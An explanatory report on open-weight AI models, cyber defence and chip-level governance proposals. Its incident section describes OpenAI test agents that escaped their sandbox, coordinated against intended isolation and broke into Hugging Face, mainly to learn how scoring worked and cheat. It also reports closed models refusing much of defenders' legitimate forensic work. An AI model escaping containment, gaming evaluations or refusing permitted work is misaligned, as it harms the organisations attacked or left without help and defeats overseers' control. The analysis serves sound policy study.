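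The figures of 0.10 million and 305 million tokens come from different tests, so they do not show that one filter was 3,000 times better than another. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a model could predict the text of medical papers, which probably depends a good deal on vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested when it could answer difficult factual questions. The two studies also used different models and covered different subjects.

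### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a laboratory technique from novels and recipes. But it can learn rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost anything people write. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

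Hacking skill consists partly of facts, such as descriptions of known flaws, and filtering the training data could remove some of these. Much of the rest is ordinary programming skill. Exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require reading unfamiliar code, understanding how a program uses memory, and testing and correcting one's own code. A filter that removed all the relevant text would leave a poor coding model, and few people would choose it over a rival's. A hacking agent can also read the target's code while it works, so much of the information it needs is in the prompt.

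The gpt-oss results fit this explanation. Specialised training in hacking added little to the model because its main weaknesses were general. Removing such material from the training data may therefore have little effect too. This is only an inference from one model in 2025, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills that are useful to both attackers and defenders.

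Even for factual knowledge, the filter may have to be broad. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far favours filtering out a whole scientific field over removing a niche topic within one. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering out medicine also made models worse at biology questions, and suppression added to the loss at every model size. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory might reasonably object to a model that lacks knowledge of its field.

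### How to measure resistance to tampering

Developers have no agreed way to prove that a safeguard lasts. Casper and colleagues list steps, tokens, computing power and effort as measures in use, and results can vary greatly with the test settings. Designers often report that their safeguard survived thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other researchers have attacked safeguards added after training, the safeguards have typically failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter and acknowledge that someone else might find a more effective attack.

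Most tests also cover only further training. Casper and colleagues note that other changes, including quantisation, can weaken a model's safety. They want researchers to test safeguards against a wide range of changes and find out which tests are essential, since trying everything would be too expensive. A narrow standard test could do harm if developers built superficial safeguards just to pass it.

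The most useful measure would be an attacker's total cost of success, including data, expertise and computing. By that measure, the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* look less impressive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about $50, so even if suppression made it 20 times as expensive, it would cost only $1,000. Suitable data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data.

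The protection this gives depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues took their protein sequences from a public database, so data was hardly an obstacle. Dangerous laboratory instructions should be harder to collect, though nobody has established how good the data would have to be. If the first group to succeed shares its result, others won't have to repeat all the work.

Another approach, which Maiwald and colleagues describe from other researchers' work, is to try to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to people it trusts. Anyone with suitable data might still teach the public version the missing knowledge. Defenders who needed the complete version would also have to go through the developer and accept whatever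 checks and refusals came with its service.

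## The Hugging Face breach and the case for models users control

In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, was investigating a breach. It first turned to closed models, but they refused much of the work, so it did the analysis with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. Within two weeks, Nvidia was citing the case to policymakers as a reason not to restrict open models.

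### How OpenAI's agents got in

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Its benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 problems built from real software flaws, and a model must write working attack code for each. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual deployment safeguards off to measure their full ability. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected their sandbox to the outside, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold material about the test.

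OpenAI said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks.

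Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know whose agents were involved. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

Accounts of the attack give very different numbers, partly because they count different things.

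| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents OpenAI launched in the tests | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used a shared message board, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 | Agents from the board that joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files the agents put on the board | Wijk and colleagues |
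| More than 17,000 | Events in the log of the attack | Hugging Face |

The last figure has also been reported as a number of agents. SnipVote's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to contain runaway AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of CNBC's report, says Hugging Face faced more than 17,000 "runaway agents". That number is almost certainly the count of logged events, since Nvidia itself had written of 17,000 "actions" in July. If 700 agents produced 17,000 events, each produced about 24 on average.

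### What the closed models refused and what GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. To work out from the log what the agents had done, the team then had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the disclosure, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

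The disclosure did not name these models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that a longer account on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". This wording suggests that the models helped with some of it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, names the same two models.

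The team then built analysis agents on GLM-5.2 and ran them over the whole log. The agents reconstructed the order of events, extracted traces that could reveal the intruders elsewhere, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It gives no error rate, which would be useful because the log was full of misleading material. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS security training institute, describes agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code that looked like malware. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell this code from real malware.

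Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on "our own infrastructure", according to its disclosure, which doesn't specify the machines. According to Forkast, the model has 744 billion parameters, so its weights take up 372 GB at 4 bits each and 744 GB at 8 bits. It needs a server like the ones that run Mistral Large 4. A reader commenting on the disclosure claimed that four DGX Sparks would be enough. Together they have 512 GB of memory, which fits the 4-bit weights, but they would be slow. Another reader asked whether a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough for a small company. The incident doesn't show whether it would be, because Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to use a far larger model.

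Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face says none of this data left its environment, but that can only be true of the GLM-5.2 analysis, because the team had already sent real attack commands to commercial services.

Later accounts gave the model more credit than Hugging Face did. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says that Hugging Face used it to "contain the intrusion", while Hugging Face's disclosure credits it only with the forensic analysis. That analysis would have shown which credentials to revoke, so it probably helped with the clean-up. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because the runs of many agents, including those coordinating the attack, had ended.

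### Letting defenders through

A provider can reduce wrongful refusals by checking who its customers are and relaxing safeguards for those who defend networks, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the program only after the breach, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention any earlier application to this or a similar program. Earlier membership would have helped only if the team had used OpenAI's models, since the models that refused were Anthropic's.

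Anthropic had its own programme for selected defenders, Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) describes it as a competitor to OpenAI's Daybreak, a platform that helps organisations find and fix flaws in their software. A company with access to a vendor's model for finding flaws in advance may still need permission to use it to investigate an attack.

Lee thinks defenders should not rely on such permission. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote after co-authoring a post-mortem for heads of security. A team that discovers during an attack that it needs an exemption may not get one in time. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) that a provider might also flag the account of a customer who submits malicious code (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Even a company with trusted access still has to send its data to the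 provider.

The advantage of trusted access is that the provider can still watch for abuse and withdraw the permission. An invented example shows how much it could improve on a filter that treats everyone alike. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests containing live attack code, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. If *H* is the harm prevented by refusing one attacker and *C* is the cost of refusing one defender, blocking all the requests is worthwhile only if

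10 × *H* > 990 × *C*

so refusing an attacker has to prevent more than 99 times as much harm as refusing a defender causes. If the provider verifies 900 of the defenders and lets them through, only 90 remain blocked, and the ratio falls to 9. An open model of similar ability lowers both *H* and *C*, because the attacker and the defender can each go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, drew a more radical conclusion from the incident, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." That doesn't follow, because some attackers give up when a closed model refuses them instead of switching to an open one. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run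 themselves before they need it.

### Privacy, freedom and independent research

Some people need to keep their data from a government for years, much longer than the few days Hugging Face wanted to keep its data from a supplier. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her questions stay there. Gladstein adds that closed services usually require a card from a bank the provider accepts, which shuts out many people under authoritarian governments.

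He has spent two years working through the Human Rights Foundation to help activists use AI. The activists have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more safely. But he concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that the models that run on a phone are too weak for the personal agents activists need. A dissident would therefore need a fairly expensive computer to get the privacy he describes. He also claims that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model, although a state that controls the network can block the download site. A local model also gives no protection if the police seize the laptop or have put spyware on it.

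Privacy is still the hardest argument for closed providers to answer. They can promise not to look at a customer's data, but they may have to obey the authorities in countries where they do business. Trusted-access schemes make the problem worse by asking users to identify themselves.

Independent researchers also need open weights so that they can change a model and measure the result. The experiments on removing refusals and filtering training data depended on this, and it let Anthropic test an altered GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai. By contrast, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could investigate the July breach only because OpenAI let them. They worked on its premises for six days, examined what it gave them, and had agreed that it could redact non-public information. They praised the company's cooperation and reported no important redactions. Open weights would not have replaced the transcripts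 OpenAI provided, because researchers need the operator's records as well as the model to find out what agents did in a particular incident.

### The July letter

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The campaign was prompted by the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against such models.

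The letter began with 25 signatories. PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August. The list Microsoft hosted later that month has about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of them on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models. They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

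Their argument about concentrated power goes beyond security. They argue in the letter that if a few companies control all the strong models, each becomes a single point of failure and its customers become dependent on it. A month earlier, in June, the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone got around Fable's safeguards, Forlini reports. Customers who depended on those models had no copy to fall back on, which supports the letter's argument. But open weights spread the ability to run a model more widely than the ability to build one. Users of GLM-5.2 can keep their copies forever, but they depend on Z.ai or one of its few competitors for a better model.

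Many of the signatories would gain commercially if Washington followed their advice. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines to run them on, and many of the smaller companies build products that are cheaper to run without paying for a closed model. Commercial gain is a weaker explanation for OpenAI and Google, because, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes, they depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic, the one frontier laboratory that did not sign. Signing required little of them, however, because the letter commits nobody to publishing any weights. Their signatures still count against Gladstein's claim that the leading American AI companies are opposed to open models.

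### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 100 partners, who promised to develop open tools for securing software and AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Nvidia presented the Hugging Face investigation as proof that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and it asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

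Most of the first contributions were tools that work alongside a model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributes to a system for verifying agents' identities, IBM and Red Hat provide digitally signed software fixes, and Microsoft has a scanner that uses several AI agents to look for flaws and debate whether they are real. Such tools could make many organisations safer whether their models are open or closed, which is a good reason to support the Alliance. But they are little help in deciding whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking.

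The Alliance proposes to address misuse by combining openness with safeguards, evaluation, rapid repairs and "clear rules against malicious misuse". In its founding statement, it does not explain how anyone would enforce such rules on a person who runs a downloaded model in private. It correctly points out that closed models can be misused too, but their providers can at least respond to misuse.

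### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on the company's website the day the Alliance launched, writing that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models that lack dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter that they help competition and give customers more control. He also wrote that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

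His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a model might never be published. He thinks his second concern, misuse and models with dangerous aims of their own, does apply more strongly to open weights. He proposes keeping advanced chips from China, stopping companies from copying American models by training on their outputs at industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

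Amodei rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His best example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Software is different because a company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, so a model that finds flaws quickly may favour whoever looks first, who can be the defender.

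Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it sells closed models. Amodei answers that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and that this has never been his goal. He deserves credit for opposing the measure that would help his company most directly. But the measures he supports could also help Anthropic, because they would slow its Chinese competitors by reducing their access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

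Mandatory testing would affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model fails, the developer can add filters or vet its customers and try again. The developer of an open model can change only the weights, so it may have to keep them private. Amodei would probably see this as the right result for a dangerous model, and he mentions research into training methods that could make open models safer. For the letter's supporters, it would mean that the strongest models stay closed even without a ban on open weights.

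### What the investigation can prove

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that the breach shows how open models "make cyber defense easier and thus increase safety." He accuses some closed laboratories of stoking fear to obtain rules that would hold back their open competitors. He would rather make people use AI responsibly than try to make the tool itself safe, because AI, like a hammer, can be used well or badly.

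The first half of his sentence is right, at least in this case, because GLM-5.2 made the defence easier. The investigators needed the same willingness that worried SaferAI, which saw the model refuse none of its hacking tasks. But "thus increase safety" doesn't follow, because the model also makes some attacks easier. The breach provides no information about how many, since its attackers did not use an open model. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), an internal OpenAI prototype that no outsider could obtain carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

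The case also doesn't show that defenders need open models as strong as the attacker's. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, yet it was still useful for reconstructing an attack by a more advanced model. Reading a log is easier than inventing the attack it records, and mainly requires a model that won't refuse to look at malicious code. Other defensive work, such as finding an unknown flaw before an attacker does, may well require the strongest model available. To help investigators, a government could therefore support capable open models for analysis while remaining cautious about the most powerful hacking models. It is uncertain how far a developer can separate the ability to analyze attacks from the ability to carry them out, since both depend on understanding code.

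The investigators also had options besides GLM-5.2. A closed model that accepted them as defenders might have done the job as well or better, though with a loss of privacy. Hugging Face did not compare the two, which was reasonable in the middle of an attack.

To find out which side gains more from open release, researchers would need to know how often defenders use open models to prevent or repair damage, how often attackers use them to cause it, and what each would have done otherwise. The tests Amodei proposes would measure what a model can do, which is only part of this. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes an Alliance project that could supply some of the missing information about defenders. The project would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses confidentially and identify the controls that keep failing. Companies could use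 it to report safeguards that blocked their own investigators, but people who attack others with a model on their own server have no reason to report anything.

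## Proposals for chips that check what they run

A person who runs a downloaded model on a private server doesn't depend on any provider but still needs chips, and only a few companies make powerful ones. Several researchers have therefore proposed building safety checks into the chips. If every suitable chip had such a check, nobody could avoid it by switching machines, and step 2 of the central argument would fail.

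Such a function is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy and share worldwide. The supply chain also runs through very few companies, mainly Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacturing. The rules could be narrow, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

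### A second processor that guards the chip

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can see the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure protects both the processor and the chip. If it detects tampering, it erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the chip.

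Suppose a company wants to run Mistral Large 4 on a server with flexHEG chips, and a hypothetical rule allows models of this size to run only with an approved filter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes what the hardware could do.

The company's server sends the weights to the chips. In the version Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the only route into each chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor can monitor. Because the model needs several chips, the guarantee processors also confirm which other chips they may exchange data with. They can check a local table or ask an outside authority for approval.

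Next, the company's software declares the computation as a list of mathematical operations and data transfers. If a model always performs the same operations, the software can declare the whole list in advance. But in a mixture of experts like Mistral Large 4, the choice of experts depends on the text, so the software has to declare each operation as it happens.

The guarantee processor compares the declaration with the rules and can repeat a random sample of the calculations to check that the chip did what the software declared. If everything matches, it signs a certificate, which the company can show a regulator without revealing its data. Otherwise, it withholds the certificate and, where the rules require enforcement, blocks the job.

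The rules can change after the chip leaves the factory. An update takes effect only if enough of the designated parties sign it, say five out of seven. A chip could stop working if it misses a regular update, which might come every three months. Petrie and colleagues leave open who these parties are. The parties could be a group of states or only the chip's owner, who could then permit anything.

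The hardest step in this example is recognising the filter. A guarantee processor monitors mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, so somebody has to turn "runs with an approved filter" into a test the processor can apply to those multiplications. Petrie and Aarne work out only one rule in detail, a limit on the total number of operations used to train a model.

Petrie and colleagues also propose a way to avoid that step, called controlled deployment. The developer encrypts the weights so that only chosen flexHEG devices can decrypt them, and those devices run the model only with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then use a powerful model on its own premises without showing anyone its patients' records. But this works only if the developer never publishes the weights in readable form, because encrypting them later has no effect on copies people already have. Controlled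 deployment is therefore an alternative to open weights, and quite attractive for users who want privacy and don't need to modify the model.

### A certificate for each model

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes a simpler scheme in which a graphics processor (GPU) would load a model's weights only if the model had a valid safety certificate. Web browsers similarly expect websites to have certificates.

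Under the proposal, a user would tell the inference software to load a file of weights, and CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs, would look for a certificate. Since nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, the certificate would show only that the file is the developer's original version. If the file matched, the GPU would load it and the user could ask the model anything. If somebody had altered the weights, the GPU would not load them. To spare hobbyists and researchers, the rule would apply only to models that reach roughly ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

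The comparison with websites is weaker than it looks. A web certificate helps a browser confirm which site it has reached and encrypt the connection, but it doesn't show that the site is honest, since fraudulent sites have certificates too. The certificate also protects a visitor who wants protection, whereas the GPU's check would restrict its owner. Even if the check worked perfectly, it would allow the original GLM-5.3 to run, and that model's refusals were easy to get around.

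CUDA is also a weak place for the check because owners decide which software they install. The author replies that new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA. One commenter would rather build the check into the chip, as Apple does to keep unapproved software off its phones. The commenter adds that some Nvidia GPUs already support attestation, and that a company called Tinfoil uses it to host open-weight models so that the host cannot read customers' conversations. This protects customers' privacy but also makes it harder for the host to notice misuse.

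The author has built a proof of concept on AMD hardware and thinks the economic problem is harder than the technical one, because Nvidia would have to limit what its products can do while demand for them is growing quickly.

### A model bound to one machine

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wrote *The Open-Weight Paradox* partly with poorer countries in mind. Many of them cannot train large models, and open weights let them use these models without depending on a foreign provider. He proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. Models at about the level of today's frontier models would run only on attested machines, with each copy bound to a single machine. Chips would also have to prove regularly that they still comply.

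The paper doesn't specify every step, but a ministry could run such a model in its own data centre roughly as follows. The ministry's machine sends a signed statement about its hardware and software to an oversight authority, which checks it and registers one copy of the model for that machine. With a valid licence, the machine can load the weights and run the model. It can check the licence offline, so a military or industrial site doesn't need an internet connection, but the ministry must renew the licence from time to time. If the ministry misses a renewal, the chip slows down instead of shutting off. An unregistered second machine would not get permission to run a copy.

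*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulates chips that restrict their own memory system and finds that this could cut performance by up to 80 per cent with little extra circuitry. At that limit, a chip that normally generates 240 tokens a second would still generate 48, which is plenty for a conversation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a harsher licensing scheme that leaves a chip with 1 per cent of its performance. The same chip would then generate 2.4 tokens a second, and an agent would take nearly five days to write a million. Neither method identifies the model, so something else has to determine when to apply it.

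The technology for binding a copy to a machine is also immature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* relies on research prototypes that prevent copying by keeping a program in a protected part of a processor. One prototype moves such programs between machines in 0.7 seconds, but its tests covered only programs with at most 16 kilobytes of stored data. Even at 4 bits per weight, the weights of GLM-5.2 take up about 23 million times as much space.

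The paper claims that its rules don't restrict how anyone deploys a model, which is hard to reconcile with binding the strongest models to registered machines. If users need an authority's permission for each copy, the result is closer to controlled deployment than to an open-weight release by Alibaba or Z.ai.

### What exists and what would have to be invented

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and grouped them by how close they are to practical use. The table lists some of them and shows which people each group could reach.

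| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms | Whom they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Hosts' usage records, hosts' power to refuse customers, inspections of data centres, export controls | Hosts' customers, known data centres and buyers of new chips |
| Near-term | Identity checks by hosts, chip registries, software that checks a chip's location, attestation on existing commercial chips | Mostly hosts and registered owners |
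| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG certificates, attestation secure against a hostile owner, hardware licences and off-switches | Anyone who uses a chip with the feature |
| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically, chip-level limits on linking chips | Developers of large models |

Nearly everything that works today depends on a host or a known data centre, and someone running a model at home needs neither. The mechanisms that could apply to that person still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious ones, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. In April 2026 Ansari still listed it among the mechanisms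 that need research, so that goal looks out of reach.

Attestation is more developed because cloud customers already want it. Nvidia's H100 can prove what firmware it is running and protect a customer's data during processing. But Ansari reports that these features did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, such as running Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ansari also reports that Nvidia designed them for shared data centres, where the host controls the building. They do not protect the GPU against an owner who wants to defeat the check.

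Location checks may be the cheapest addition. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. Researchers whom Ansari cites think a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. This would help a government find smuggled chips, but a chip's location doesn't reveal which model it is running.

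### Altered copies

To recognise a model, a chip could compute a fingerprint, a short number derived from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, so although this method is excellent for proving that a file is intact, it is a poor way to identify a model that people are free to modify.

If regulators listed the fingerprints of forbidden models, fine-tuned or quantised copies would no longer match the list, even if someone had quantised a model only to fit it on a gaming card. Chips that ran only listed models would block these altered copies, but they would also block every harmless adaptation that nobody had registered. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from others. Regulators would have to test a large share of these or rely on their makers' claims.

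Exempting weaker models, as the forum post suggests, would shorten the list, but the chip would then need to work out how capable an unlabelled model is. A model's size is only a rough guide to its capability. If models that fit on one graphics card keep catching up with frontier models within about a year, any limit based on size would soon exempt models it was meant to cover.

A chip could also check what a model is doing rather than which model it is. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on secure hardware could review a chip's activity logs for signs of forbidden work. This might distinguish training from ordinary use. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them on workloads designed to fool them. Telling an attacker from a defender is much harder. Anthropic's safeguards failed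 to do so when Hugging Face was investigating its breach. A rule built into a chip would fail in the same way, and switching to another model would not get around it.

### Old chips and other makers

Most of the chips that people already own would have none of these checks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work.

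*The Open-Weight Paradox* replies that rules can work without covering everything at once. When governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, they let people keep using old equipment but required new products to meet a stricter standard. Similarly, the share of computing power outside the rules would shrink as new chips arrived.

If total computing power doubled every year and all the new chips complied, the old chips' share would shrink to a sixteenth after four years, but every old chip that hadn't broken could still be in use. A small remainder of ozone-depleting emissions does little harm because the damage depends on the total, whereas an attacker needs only one server, however small its share of the world's computing power. Chips that are too old to train a leading model can also go on running one for years. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is therefore much too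 short for the use of open weights.

To speed things up, Petrie and Aarne propose adding the guarantee processor to existing machines, for example by replacing a server's network card. That could work well in large data centres, whose owners have a business to protect and expect inspections, but someone who wants to avoid the check would not install the card.

Manufacturers outside the scheme could also sell chips without the check. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B already runs on Apple laptops, so a check in Nvidia's software alone would not cover even the small models. A US law could bind American companies, but Chinese companies would then have a new selling point, chips without the check. Ansari calls the concentration of chip manufacturing a window of opportunity that may close before the hardware is ready. The experts he cites disagree about how fast China is catching up. One considers it generations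 behind in key manufacturing equipment, while another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs.

### A focus on the largest models

Proponents often answer these problems by limiting their proposals to frontier developers. O'Gara and colleagues want to govern the handful of developers that train models on very large clusters, often more than 100,000 H100s, and leave start-ups and universities alone. An older forum proposal, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, similarly expects that small research groups would rarely encounter its rules. It concedes that no hardware can resist an extremely capable hostile owner indefinitely, but argues that good records of who has each chip would make it hard for such an owner to collect hundreds of thousands.

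This is a good answer for training, but once a frontier model's weights are public, running it is small-scale computing. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs, so a rule for clusters of more than 1,000 would have covered the training, but anyone can run the published weights on eight.

The same problem affects limits on the number of operations. Generating one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, so

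operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Processing a million tokens with Mistral Large 4, which has 52 billion active parameters, takes about 10¹⁷ operations. Petrie and Aarne's example of a training limit, 10²⁶ operations, is about a billion times higher, so an agent could work on an attack for weeks without approaching it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning also takes little computing, typically less than 1 per cent of what the original training used. He found no comprehensive proposal for governing the computing used to run models.

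Rules for training could still help before a release. If a government learned from signed records that a developer had trained an unusually powerful model, it could ask for tests while the weights were still private. That would have been useful with GLM-5.3 if China had taken part, though Z.ai announced the danger itself two weeks before publishing the weights.

### Privacy, power and the Clipper chip

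A chip that proves its compliance may reveal a good deal about its owner. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance and expose companies' trade secrets. FlexHEG reduces this risk by checking compliance on the device and releasing only a signed result, such as confirmation that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations. Petrie and colleagues also want the whole design to be open source, so that every party can look for hidden functions.

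Even a plain yes or no can reveal too much in some countries. The dissident Gladstein describes runs a model on her laptop so that nobody learns what she is planning. If her laptop had to register its model with an authority and renew a licence, her government would know that she had the model and could refuse the renewal. The laptop might fall under an exemption for small machines, but a future government could lower the limit. To guard against such abuse, *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes giving civil society groups formal seats in the oversight body, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions. Those protections seem weakest where people most need them, because a government that jails dissidents is unlikely to give their supporters a seat.

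Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected to licensing and surveillance of AI models in general. He expected them to concentrate power unsustainably and wanted society to have the means to defend itself. Chip controls would concentrate power among states as well as companies. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States, and only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs. Other governments would have reason to fear an off-switch that the US government could influence. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues gave up on fully automatic on-device compliance checks partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty. Requiring several governments to approve each use of the switch would help, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

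New controls can also create new weaknesses. If one authority can disable thousands of chips, thieves and hostile states have a strong reason to steal its keys. A faulty compulsory update could stop all users, including hospitals and power companies, and a chip that wrongly detects tampering could destroy itself. Ansari thinks the security need not be perfect, but it would have to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave traces when a state tampers with its own chips, as nuclear safeguards do. However, traces deter only owners who expect an inspection, and nobody regularly inspects servers in private homes.

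The US government tried to build a control into a chip in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of the key to every chip, so investigators with legal authority could listen in. Businesses and civil liberties groups objected, and few private customers wanted a telephone the government could unlock when they could get encryption without that feature. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. The government abandoned the project within a few years.

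*The Open-Weight Paradox* draws the opposite lesson from the same period. It points out that the United States failed to restrict the export of encryption because software is easy to copy, and concludes that governments should control hardware instead. But the Clipper chip was hardware, and it failed too because people could choose something else, just as they can now choose an older GPU or a chip from a maker outside the scheme.

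Clipper is an imperfect precedent for flexHEG, however. It used a secret algorithm and gave the government access to what people said, whereas flexHEG would be open to inspection and would provide a certificate about a computation. Clipper was also voluntary. A compulsory scheme for new AI chips could be harder to avoid, at least for companies that need thousands of them, because a data-centre GPU is much harder to replace than an encryption program.

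### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

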